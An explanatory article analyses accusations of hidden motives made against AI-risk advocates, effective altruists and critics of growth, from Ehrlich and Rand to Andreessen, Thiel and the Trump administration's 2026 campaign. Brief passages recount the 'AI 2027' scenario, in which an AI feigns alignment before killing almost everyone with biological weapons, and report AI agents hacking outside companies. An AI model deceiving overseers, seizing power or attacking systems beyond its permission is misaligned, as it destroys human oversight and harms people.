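# Ideological motives attributed to AI-risk advocates and critics of technology

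## Who is accused, and of what?

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe are often told that their stated reasons are not their real ones. People who criticise technology or economic growth are told the same. Their accusers say the real aim is fewer humans, machines in place of humans, an end to growth, or power and profit for a few. A motive attribution is a claim that a person's stated reason for a view is not the real one, or not the whole of it. Investors, officials, philosophers and journalists have made such claims about people who warn about AI, and some of those people have made them about each other.

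### The people who warn about AI

An AI-risk advocate is someone who argues publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. Advocates usually start with the trend in capability. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2026) briefly argues that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models is more intelligent than the last, and that there is no good reason to expect the series to stop just below the human level. Advocates also hold that nobody has a reliable way to make such a system follow human instructions and values (researchers call this the alignment problem), and that a system with other goals and more ability than its makers might displace them.

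Alexander helped write "AI 2027", a scenario from April 2025. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Pinker (2026) retells one of its endings with some scorn. In his retelling, the AI waits until alignment looks solved, delivers cures and enormous wealth, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from one in five to one in three. An AI-risk advocate can therefore consider catastrophe unlikely but still likely enough to act on.

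In May 2023 hundreds of people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signers, who may agree on little else, included more than a hundred professors of AI and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Some of the accused are academic researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning publicly about AI in 2023 (Hinton left a job at Google to do so). LeCun, who now runs an AI company, is not worried. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human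 power, at 10% or more. The respondents are not necessarily advocates, but the worry clearly extends well beyond the people who campaign about it.

Company leaders are in a stranger position because they build and sell the AI they warn about. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all called for slower AI development by late September 2026.

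Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. AI became more important to the movement largely through longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time. Extinction would end the present generation and prevent all later ones, so longtermists give even a modest chance of it great weight.

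EA money pays for part of the work on AI safety, and many adherents have taken jobs at the leading AI companies. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, gives the example of Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, which reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Effective altruists overlap heavily with rationalists, a community that grew up around blogs, chiefly LessWrong and Alexander's own, and that tries to reason with less bias. Who belongs to EA is disputed. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, both reject the label, but *Time* magazine found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders.

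Campaigners for a pause, such as PauseAI, a group founded in 2023, want governments to halt the training of more powerful AI systems, at least until someone can show that they are safe. They see the AI companies as their opponent, and some former employees now speak of the companies in the same way. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because, in Coxon's view, it was "gambling with our lives". The campaigners' relations with effective altruism (EA) can be just as bad. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) wants "humanists" to take over the lead from a movement that Williams thinks has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

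### Critics of technology, critics of growth, and accelerationists

A critic of technology is a writer who argues that some technologies, or industrial technology as a whole, damage human life or freedom. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the American historian Lewis Mumford made such arguments in the mid-twentieth century. They worried about what machinery does to work, community and independence when it runs exactly as its designers intended, not about machines escaping control. Many AI-risk advocates do not object to technology in this way; Forlini describes EA adherents who joined AI companies because they believed fervently in AI's promise as well as its danger. A few writers belong to both groups. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an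 endangered species.

Critics of growth are a different group. Degrowth is the proposal that rich countries deliberately reduce their use of energy and materials while protecting welfare. Its supporters start from ecological limits, and they distinguish a planned reduction from a recession, which cuts consumption without protecting anyone. A degrowth economist may care about AI because data centres use electricity, yet have no opinion on whether a superintelligent system could escape control.

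Accelerationists oppose all of these groups and want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. Members of one accelerationist movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers". "Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for AI-risk advocates that journalists and officials have since adopted.

### The accusations

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) names "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" as an enemy and describes it as a nihilistic wish, fashionable among elites, for fewer people, less energy and more death. Elsewhere he lists "existential risk" with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "de-growth", which he treats as names for a single campaign against technology and life that has run for six decades. The sentence on deceleration makes several accusations, which need separate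 definitions because someone could believe any one of them and reject the rest.

One charge is that the accused want fewer people to be born. In its strong form, this is a charge of anti-natalism, the view that bringing new people into existence is wrong or always harms the child. The weaker form is only that they would like a smaller population, perhaps to protect the climate or wild land. Someone who wants a smaller population can still think birth is a blessing, and someone who chooses not to have children may hold neither view.

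A second accusation is that they want humanity replaced. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. People often confuse it with transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond current human biological limits. A transhumanist may hope to live for three hundred years and still be horrified at the thought of AI replacing humanity.

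In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Torres (2025) brings the replacement charge against the AI industry as a whole and compares its ambitions with those of twentieth-century eugenicists. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru also coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that they argue drive the pursuit of advanced AI: transhumanism, extropianism (an early, optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (which expects machine intelligence to surpass ours and transform the world), cosmism (which envisions settling space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The acronym groups many AI-risk advocates with the people racing to build the technology those advocates fear.

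The same charge comes from inside the AI-risk camp. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) directs it at utilitarians who work for AI companies. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, and Hendrycks argues that some of them might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction.

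AI-risk advocates are accused of wanting the economy to stop growing or to shrink. Slowing one technology seems much less drastic than ending growth, but Andreessen links the two in his manifesto. He argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Population is levelling off or falling and resources are limited, he says, so only technology can sustain growth. A reader who accepts this and expects AI to be the main technology of the century will see a call to slow AI as a call against growth, whatever the caller intends.

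Other accusers say the warnings serve an elite. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's rich took up EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, uses the term "Doomer Industrial Complex" for organisations with links to EA that push for tougher AI regulation.

A narrower charge is that companies promote fears of AI for profit. Alexander, who rejects it, describes three versions. The first is that the fears advertise the product, since an AI that could kill everyone must be capable enough to do accounting. The second is that they distract the public, because newspapers that cover extinction have less space for plagiarism or water use. The third and most popular is that they help companies achieve regulatory capture, the bending of rules to favour the firms they are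 meant to restrain. If the public comes to think AI is too dangerous for all but a few trusted companies, those companies lose their competitors. The science writer Ball makes a broader claim in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity.

Each of these accusations could be true of somebody, but they cannot all be true of the same person. Somebody who wants fewer people and less energy use does not also want to fill the galaxy with minds, and an opponent of growth would be unlikely to plot to enrich AI companies.

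### What a motive attribution consists of

A motive attribution consists of the concern a person states, the goal the accuser says lies behind it, and the evidence connecting the two. Accusers often leave out one of these. A writer in Salon (2024) points out that Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy donor who warns that the race to build human-level AI could kill everyone, also put $25 million into Anthropic and led its first large funding round, worth $124 million. This gives a stated concern and a piece of evidence, but the goal still needs to be named. Tallinn could have invested to make a return, to gain influence, or because he thought a careful company at the front of the race was better than a careless one.

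Not every attack on a person's values is a motive attribution. A memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 said that effective altruists care too much about shrimp, which may be a disagreement with a view they state openly.

Accusers allege several kinds of hidden motive, including ideology and self-interest, and each calls for different evidence. Those who allege an ideological motive claim that the person is using the warning to reshape the world in a certain way. Evidence for this would come from the person's writing and collaborators, though belonging to a group is weak evidence of what someone wants. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left, but that figure doesn't show what a particular effective altruist wants from AI policy. Those who allege self-interest claim that the person gains money, status or power, which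 can be checked against shareholdings, salaries and lobbying.

Psychological explanations trace a view to causes the person may not be aware of, such as fear, resentment or an attraction to the idea of apocalypse. Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also attributes "ressentiment", a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage, to the people who hold those ideas. In September 2026 Alexander accused Pinker of having said or repeated that advocates are paranoid and fear AI only because they are male. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) denied ever calling Alexander paranoid, stood by calling most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", and replied that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person. Psychological explanations are the hardest to check, and they fit either side equally well, since a critic can attribute an optimist's calm to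 wishful thinking.

### Three tests

Nobody can look inside another person's head, but people leave records, and three kinds of record help.

The first test is what the accused have written. Old and private writing is better evidence than a press release, and its date can help show whether a belief came before or after the financial interest. Alexander points to a 62-page discussion from October 2013, years before Anthropic existed, in which Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence. Such a text is weaker evidence of why the person holds the belief now.

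The second is which policies they support. This is useful when the stated concern and the alleged goal would lead someone to support different policies. A company leader seeking regulatory capture should favor rules that burden small rivals and oppose rules that stop the leader's own next model, while a leader who fears catastrophe should accept both.

The third kind of evidence about motive is what people do with their money and their work, because these choices can require sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now warns about AI full-time, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Giving up money is evidence against greed as a motive but not against ideology, since believers make sacrifices too.

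In all three tests, a fact supports the accusation only if it would be more likely with the hidden motive than without it. If nine in ten sincere people and nine in ten insincere people would have made the same donation, we can't use the donation to judge whether the donor is sincere.

In an invented example, a retired engineer campaigns against a dam above her town, saying that it could burst. The developer replies that she really wants to keep newcomers out, because the dam would supply water for two thousand new houses. As evidence, he cites her membership in a club that opposes building in the valley. Her stated concern is a flood, and her alleged goal is to keep new houses out of the valley. The alleged motive is partly ideological and partly self-interested, since her own house overlooks the valley.

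Her writings go back eleven years and include four articles on weak rock under dams, published before anyone had proposed the houses, and one letter to the local paper complaining about traffic. She says she would accept the dam if the builders moved it half a mile north, onto granite. This is the strongest evidence of her motive, because the northern dam would supply just as many houses, and a person who only wanted the valley empty would have opposed it too. She spent £3,000 of her savings on a survey of the rock and pays her club £20 a year. Her club membership is the developer's only evidence, and it is consistent with either motive, since the club also opposes the dam and would attract anyone who feared it. She probably does dislike the idea of two thousand new neighbours, but fear of a flood explains far more of what she has done. Whatever her motives, the survey can be used to check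 whether the rock will hold.

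## How did a charge against environmentalists come to be made against people who fear AI?

Free-market writers began accusing environmentalists of wanting fewer people and less industry around 1970. The same charge against people who fear AI did not become prominent until more than forty years later. The critics of environmentalism could quote from two books. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich called for an end to population growth. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) called for an end to industrial growth as well.

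### What Ehrlich and the Club of Rome proposed

Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He wanted the United States to stop its population growing, first through incentives and penalties such as a tax on cribs and nappies, but "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He considered adding temporary sterilants to water or staple foods, but set the idea aside partly because no suitable drug existed. When an Indian minister proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should have offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments to support what he called "coercion in a good cause".

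Famine on the scale Ehrlich predicted never came. Farmers in India and elsewhere adopted higher-yielding wheat and rice, and world population has more than doubled since 1968. Ehrlich had said in print that he wanted fewer births and would accept force to get them. His accusers added that he disliked people, but his stated reason was that more births would mean more starvation, and someone who cared a great deal about people could hold that view.

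Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, scientists and officials. Their computer model tracked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, industry uses up the easiest resources to reach and has to spend more and more capital extracting the rest. Industrial output then collapses during the twenty-first century, followed by population. When the team doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. The runs that avoided collapse held population and industrial capital steady, and one assumed perfectly effective birth control and an average of two children per family. The team did not propose compulsion, and they expected education, art and research to keep growing.

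Later books from the same circles gave accusers more material. In *Ecoscience* (1977), Ehrlich, Anne Ehrlich and John Holdren imagined a "Planetary Regime" that might manage the world's resources and calculate how many people each region could support. In *The First Global Revolution* (1991), a Club of Rome report, Alexander King and Bertrand Schneider wrote that humanity needed a common enemy to unite against, and that pollution, global warming and famine would serve as one. Since people cause these dangers, they concluded, "The real enemy, then, is humanity itself." They meant that people had to change their behaviour, but critics of environmentalism have quoted the line as a confession.

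People who feared that predictions of catastrophe could lead to tyranny had real cases to point to, because governments had used force to limit births. India sterilised about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure or by force, and China introduced its one-child policy a few years later. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the Chinese policy partly to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had encountered population modelling in the Club of Rome's style at a 1978 conference in Helsinki.

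### Rand, Simon and Zubrin

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand published her essay "The Anti-Industrial Revolution" in 1971, the year after the first Earth Day. She granted that smog and filthy rivers were bad for people, but thought better technology would solve these problems. She argued that environmentalists really opposed technology itself, and that their immediate goal was to destroy what remained of capitalism and set up a "global dictatorship". She thought many of them had said so openly. She also attributed a deeper psychological motive to them, a hatred of achievement and of the human mind.

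In another essay in the same collection, Rand explains why a movement might change its stated reasons while keeping its goal. Marxists, she wrote, used to promise that socialism would make enough shoes for everybody, and when it failed to, they announced that going barefoot was better. The story may fit the environmentalists of the time who wanted an end to capitalism, but it fits the wider movement badly. Environmental groups campaigned for laws that helped the United States cut its main air pollutants by more than two thirds between 1970 and 2020, while its economy more than tripled. If their real aim had been to shut down industry, they would have had little reason to want filters and catalytic converters, which let factories and cars keep running with less pollution.

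The economist Julian Simon attacked the forecasts and mostly left motives alone. He had once shared Ehrlich's worry and worked on ways to market birth control. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) he argued that when a material runs short its price rises, which leads people to find more of it, use less or invent a substitute, and that they usually end up better off than before the shortage. He also argued that population growth helps in the long run because more people means more inventors.

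In 1980 Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that $1,000 worth of five metals would be cheaper, after inflation, in ten years. All five fell in price, and Ehrlich posted him a cheque for $576.07. Simon was partly lucky in the decade he got. In 2010 the economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran the bet over the twentieth century and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. But the bet gave later optimists a story about people who wrongly predict disaster, which they now tell about AI. The argument concerns the reliability of forecasts and doesn't depend on the forecasters being insincere.

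Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who campaigns for the settlement of Mars, attacks "antihumanism" in *Merchants of Despair* (2012). He defines it as the belief that human beings are a blight whose numbers and ambitions must be restrained. He traces it from the economist Thomas Malthus through the eugenicists and the Nazis to the population programmes of the 1960s, and then to the campaigns against the pesticide DDT, nuclear power and carbon emissions. He argues that if resources are fixed, every new person is a threat to everyone already alive.

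Zubrin's case is strongest on forced sterilisation and abortion, for which there are records and victims. It is weaker on DDT. He blames environmentalists for millions of deaths from malaria, but the American ban of 1972 left other countries free to spray DDT against mosquitoes. Tracing environmentalism back to Malthus is also poor evidence of what any living person wants, since a campaigner can agree with Malthus that resources are limited and conclude that rich people should eat less beef.

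### The charge reaches AI

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) The other nominees included a group campaigning against genetically modified food, so AI-risk advocates already shared a list with environmentalists. The best-known winners were Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither man was personally a Luddite. He objected that their warnings encouraged people hostile to technology in general and would make AI research harder to support. His objection concerned the warnings' effects, and he had little evidence of those effects beyond the warnings themselves.

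The e/acc movement began on Twitter in 2022 among mostly pseudonymous writers, and its name is a play on effective altruism. *Forbes* identified the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The founders argued that life and civilisation naturally spread by capturing and using more energy, and that markets and AI continue the process. On this view, anyone who wants to slow AI is resisting growth itself, so e/acc members can apply the word "decel" both to a degrowth economist and to a programmer who wants to halt the training of one kind of software. Most of them would have found it awkward to accuse the programmer of preferring nature to humanity, because the founders had written that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life.

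Andreessen brought the accusation to a much larger audience. In "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023, he split the advocates into "Baptists", who believe what they say, and "bootleggers", who profit from it. He suggested that some of the Baptists exaggerate the danger to make their own work seem important, that others are "paid to be doomers", and that the rest belong to something like California's earlier apocalyptic cults. Some advocates are paid for this work, but a sincere safety researcher would also need a salary. Andreessen also asked what testable hypothesis the advocates were offering, a fair question that is unrelated to their motives.

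Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October. It lists names for the campaign against technology, starting with "existential risk" and ending with "the limits of growth", which is nearly the title of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. At the end he lists "patron saints" of his own side, including Julian Simon, Beff Jezos and John Galt, the hero of Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. This list shows where he learned to answer people who warn about AI, but he offers no evidence that any of them learned to warn about it from the Club of Rome.

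Musk, who had shared the Luddite Award, was making a related accusation by late 2023. He said that the real struggle was between humanists and "extinctionists", and his favourite example was Les Knight, an American campaigner who wants people to stop having children until the species dies out. The *New York Times* had profiled Knight a year earlier. Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that if extinctionists programmed an AI, its goal would be human extinction. He used the charge as a reason to fear AI, and aimed it at environmentalists and at the companies he thought they had influenced. Knight does hold the view Musk attributed to him, but Musk had much less evidence that anyone building AI shares it.

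AI-risk advocates have also been tempted to attribute motives to their critics. In the introduction to *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". Later in the survey, they say they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

### Thiel's argument

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has given the accusation its most elaborate form. He believes that people who spread fear of catastrophe are preparing the way for the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition takes Christ's place and rules the world before the end. He explained most of his reasoning in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024. It goes roughly as follows:

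1. Since 1945 people have had good reason to fear that technology could destroy the world. Thiel shares some of this fear, and thinks we may be sleepwalking into a war over Taiwan.

2. People who are frightened enough will accept a world government that promises to keep them safe.

3. Such a government would have to watch everyone. To stop anyone programming a dangerous AI, it would need to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

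4. It would also hold back new technology, and growth would stop.

5. Without growth, people could gain only at each other's expense. Politics would become nastier and more totalitarian, and nobody could escape by moving abroad.

6. The Antichrist is the ruler of this state, or the state itself. He would come to power by "talking about Armageddon all the time", so the people who do the talking are helping him.

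Thiel uses the second step to explain why everyone would submit to the Antichrist. In 1900 the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov wrote a story in which the Antichrist takes over the world, and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson soon wrote a novel on the same theme, but neither explained very well why people submit. Thiel thinks they submit because they fear weapons that did not yet exist when Solovyov and Benson wrote. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay for the religious magazine *First Things*, he and Sam Wolfe find the same idea in the comic *Watchmen*, whose villain unites the world by faking an alien invasion. They also cite *One World or None?*, a 1946 film that presented international control of atomic energy as a matter of life or death, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who agreed that lasting peace required world government.

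This history weakens Thiel's argument as much as it supports it. Fear of nuclear war was intense for forty years, and some eminent people asked for world government, but they did not get it. The rival states kept their weapons and independence, and signed treaties that limited some of the danger.

For the third step, Thiel can cite "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if someone invented a technology that let any small group destroy a city or more. Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective policing and global governance could then protect civilisation, and he describes a device that everyone would wear so that the authorities could watch them. He also discusses the risk of tyranny, and he does not claim that our world is already vulnerable in this way. Whether AI would make it so depends mostly on the cost of training.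 While the most capable systems need enormous data centres, inspectors can monitor those without monitoring everyone's computers. If training becomes cheap enough to do at home, Thiel's worry about surveillance becomes much harder to answer.

The fourth step is to treat a limit on AI as a limit on technology in general. Thiel grants that dangerous technologies exist, but says that no growth would be "even more dangerous", and gives the Club of Rome's programme as the example. That example may fit critics of growth, but most proposals to slow AI would not restrict vaccines, reactors or rockets.

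Finally, Thiel says that hardly anyone worries about the Antichrist, because world government looks like the cure for every other danger, and that we should therefore worry about the Antichrist more than about Armageddon. Neglect is a reason to look at a danger again, but how much to fear it still depends on how likely it is. Thiel also concedes that the world state might fail at its one purpose and that the AI might "still" go mad.

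### The lectures, and the people Thiel named

Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and journalists obtained the recordings. In the first, according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), he called this century's Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer." He meant Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In the second lecture he added Bostrom. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him calling the three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science".

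None of the three fits that description well. Thunberg said in 2022 that Germany would be making a mistake if it closed working nuclear plants and burned coal instead. Bostrom co-founded an association to promote transhumanism in 1998. Yudkowsky started his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, and began warning about it when he decided that nobody knew how to make one safe. He now wants an international treaty to stop the race. In *Time* magazine in 2023 he wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke such an agreement. That is coercion, and Thiel has good reason to object to it. But a treaty between governments is very different from a single world government, and in the same article Yudkowsky was willing to consider an exception for AI that worked only on biology.

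Thiel had paid for some of this work. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes *The Optimist*, a book about Sam Altman, which dates Thiel's funding of Yudkowsky's institute (then called the Singularity Institute) to 2005. A year later the two men and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit at Stanford, which drew futurists, transhumanists and AI researchers. Thiel may have changed his mind since, but his funding is evidence that Yudkowsky's concern with AI did not start from hostility to technology.

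Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March. On 15 July *First Things* published his second essay with Wolfe, "The Pope and the Antichrist". Il Foglio's abridgement, *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI, who, Thiel says, privately believed that he was living at the end of time. Thiel and Wolfe consider whether Benedict suspected his successor, Francis, of being the Antichrist, but favour another candidate, the Swiss theologian Hans Küng, who wanted the world's religions to agree on a shared ethic for the sake of peace. The abridgement mentions neither AI nor any of the three "legionnaires". In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) finds in the essay and lectures together a portrait of a kindly official who regulates technology and the climate.

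### The replies

The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* quotes Yudkowsky's dry reply that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's views compatible with conventional belief. Thunberg declined to comment for Lichtenberg's (2026) *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*.

Some theologians have objected in more detail. Thiel and Wolfe say that Christians should answer the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" with "Neither" and pray for new technologies. Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, replies that the Bible offers no such choice, because Armageddon is both the Antichrist's doing and his fate. Thiel also takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from his favourite verse, 1 Thessalonians 5:3. In the verse, people say these words just before sudden destruction, and interpreters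 usually read it as a warning against complacency. On that reading, it fits someone who says AI is nothing to worry about at least as well as someone who is worried.

Farrow also asks how Palantir, which gathers huge amounts of public and private data, can help protect anyone from a surveillance state. Thiel has partly conceded the point. According to The Nerd Reich, he told his audience that companies such as PayPal and Palantir try to offer alternatives to state power but get "partially co-opted".

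Lichtenberg's main objection is that the theory suits Thiel too well, since the Antichrist resembles everyone who would regulate his investments. This objection also attributes a motive, so the same tests apply to it. Thiel has obvious financial interests. He complained in the lectures that it has become "quite difficult to hide one's money", and in January 2026 he made one of his largest political donations in years to defeat a proposed tax on billionaires in California. But Farrow reports that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel decades ago to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who revived the idea of a power that holds the Antichrist back, so Thiel's interest in the subject is much older than any law on AI. He could easily be both sincere and self-interested, and Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be genuine.

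Thiel's defenders read him less literally. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale treats the Antichrist as a model for thinking about power and stresses that the danger can come from any side. Thiel told the San Francisco audience that the United States was the natural candidate both to become the Antichrist and to hold him back. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir with Thiel, which is a reason to check his argument, though it doesn't refute it.

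### Consequences and motives

Most of Thiel's argument up to 2025 concerned consequences. If fear leads to world government and world government leads to tyranny, the frightened people's good intentions don't change the result. Lichtenberg calls the legionnaires "unwitting infantry". The deceiver in the story is the future ruler. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that this ruler would probably present himself as a great philanthropist or "an effective altruist". To test this part of the argument, we would look at how regulators and treaty bodies use their power, and Yudkowsky's private wishes would hardly matter.

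Thiel did not keep strictly to warning about where fear leads. Saying that somebody "wants to stop all science" attributes a goal to them, and the records of the three people he named are evidence against that claim. His supporters can also move from warning to attributing motives. In *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, Bowyer says that Thiel objects to a planning elite using human survival as a "human shield" for its dreams of power, which is a claim about what the planners want.

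Thiel made accusations about motives outright in two closed lectures in Nashville, on 28 September and 5 October 2026. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes recordings of the lectures. Thiel said that Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV had taken up AI because it is unpopular and opposing it would make them popular. He claimed that Leo also wanted to distract people from the Catholic Church's record of child sexual abuse. His evidence was that AI is unpopular, which is true, but it would be just as unpopular if Obama and Leo were honestly worried about it. Obama had urged Democrats to develop a clear plan for AI, which is a milder position than opposing it.

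He treated effective altruists differently, saying their ideology "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Brainwashed people are sincere, so he was accusing them of delusion rather than of hiding their aims. Trump administration officials had attacked the same movement that September and were less inclined to call it sincere.

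## What did the Trump administration and its allies say about effective altruism in 2026?

The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism took off in the week after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns most of what it knows from enormous amounts of text. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and his next sentence, "This is not a marketing stunt."

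Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to move fast. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. He said that researchers who saw the danger clearly kept going because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

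Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

That same month, Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk called for slower development, after AI agents had hacked outside companies several times. Two safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced that they had left as well.

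### A hoax or an ideology?

David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast responded within days by suggesting that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. Presumably they meant that the big companies wanted to scare people away from free competitors.

Trump joined in on Monday 14 September with a series of posts on Truth Social. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump dismissed the warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and grouped it with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also asked why company heads would want regulations that could cripple their own businesses, which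 is a good question and a hard one for anyone who thinks the warnings are a sales technique.

Later that day he called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience over speakerphone. "The whole thing is a hoax."

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X from the account of its chief technology officer, Under Secretary Emil Michael. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, describes a second post, on 16 September, with a picture of Trump raising his fist over the Pentagon and the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Michael told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". By 17 September,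 Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, was describing an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

Trump's charge of a hoax and Michael's charge of ideology cannot both be true of the same people, because an ideologue believes the story that a hoaxer knows is false. Hubinger's post is evidence of belief, because a hoaxer working for Anthropic would have chosen a story that flattered the company. Hubinger instead told the public that his employer had no plan for the most serious problem it faced, while it was preparing to sell its shares on the stock market.

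Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had brought effective altruism into a fight with Anthropic months earlier. The company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a risk to the military's supply chain. He accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Forlini quotes these words alongside Michael's. Effective altruism explains little about the dispute, because many people with no interest in it also object to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

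### Sankar and the Leninist vanguard

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, supported the campaign with an extended argument in *The Free Press* on the day of Trump's posts. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and says its money runs through the institutions that build AI and the ones that hope to govern it.

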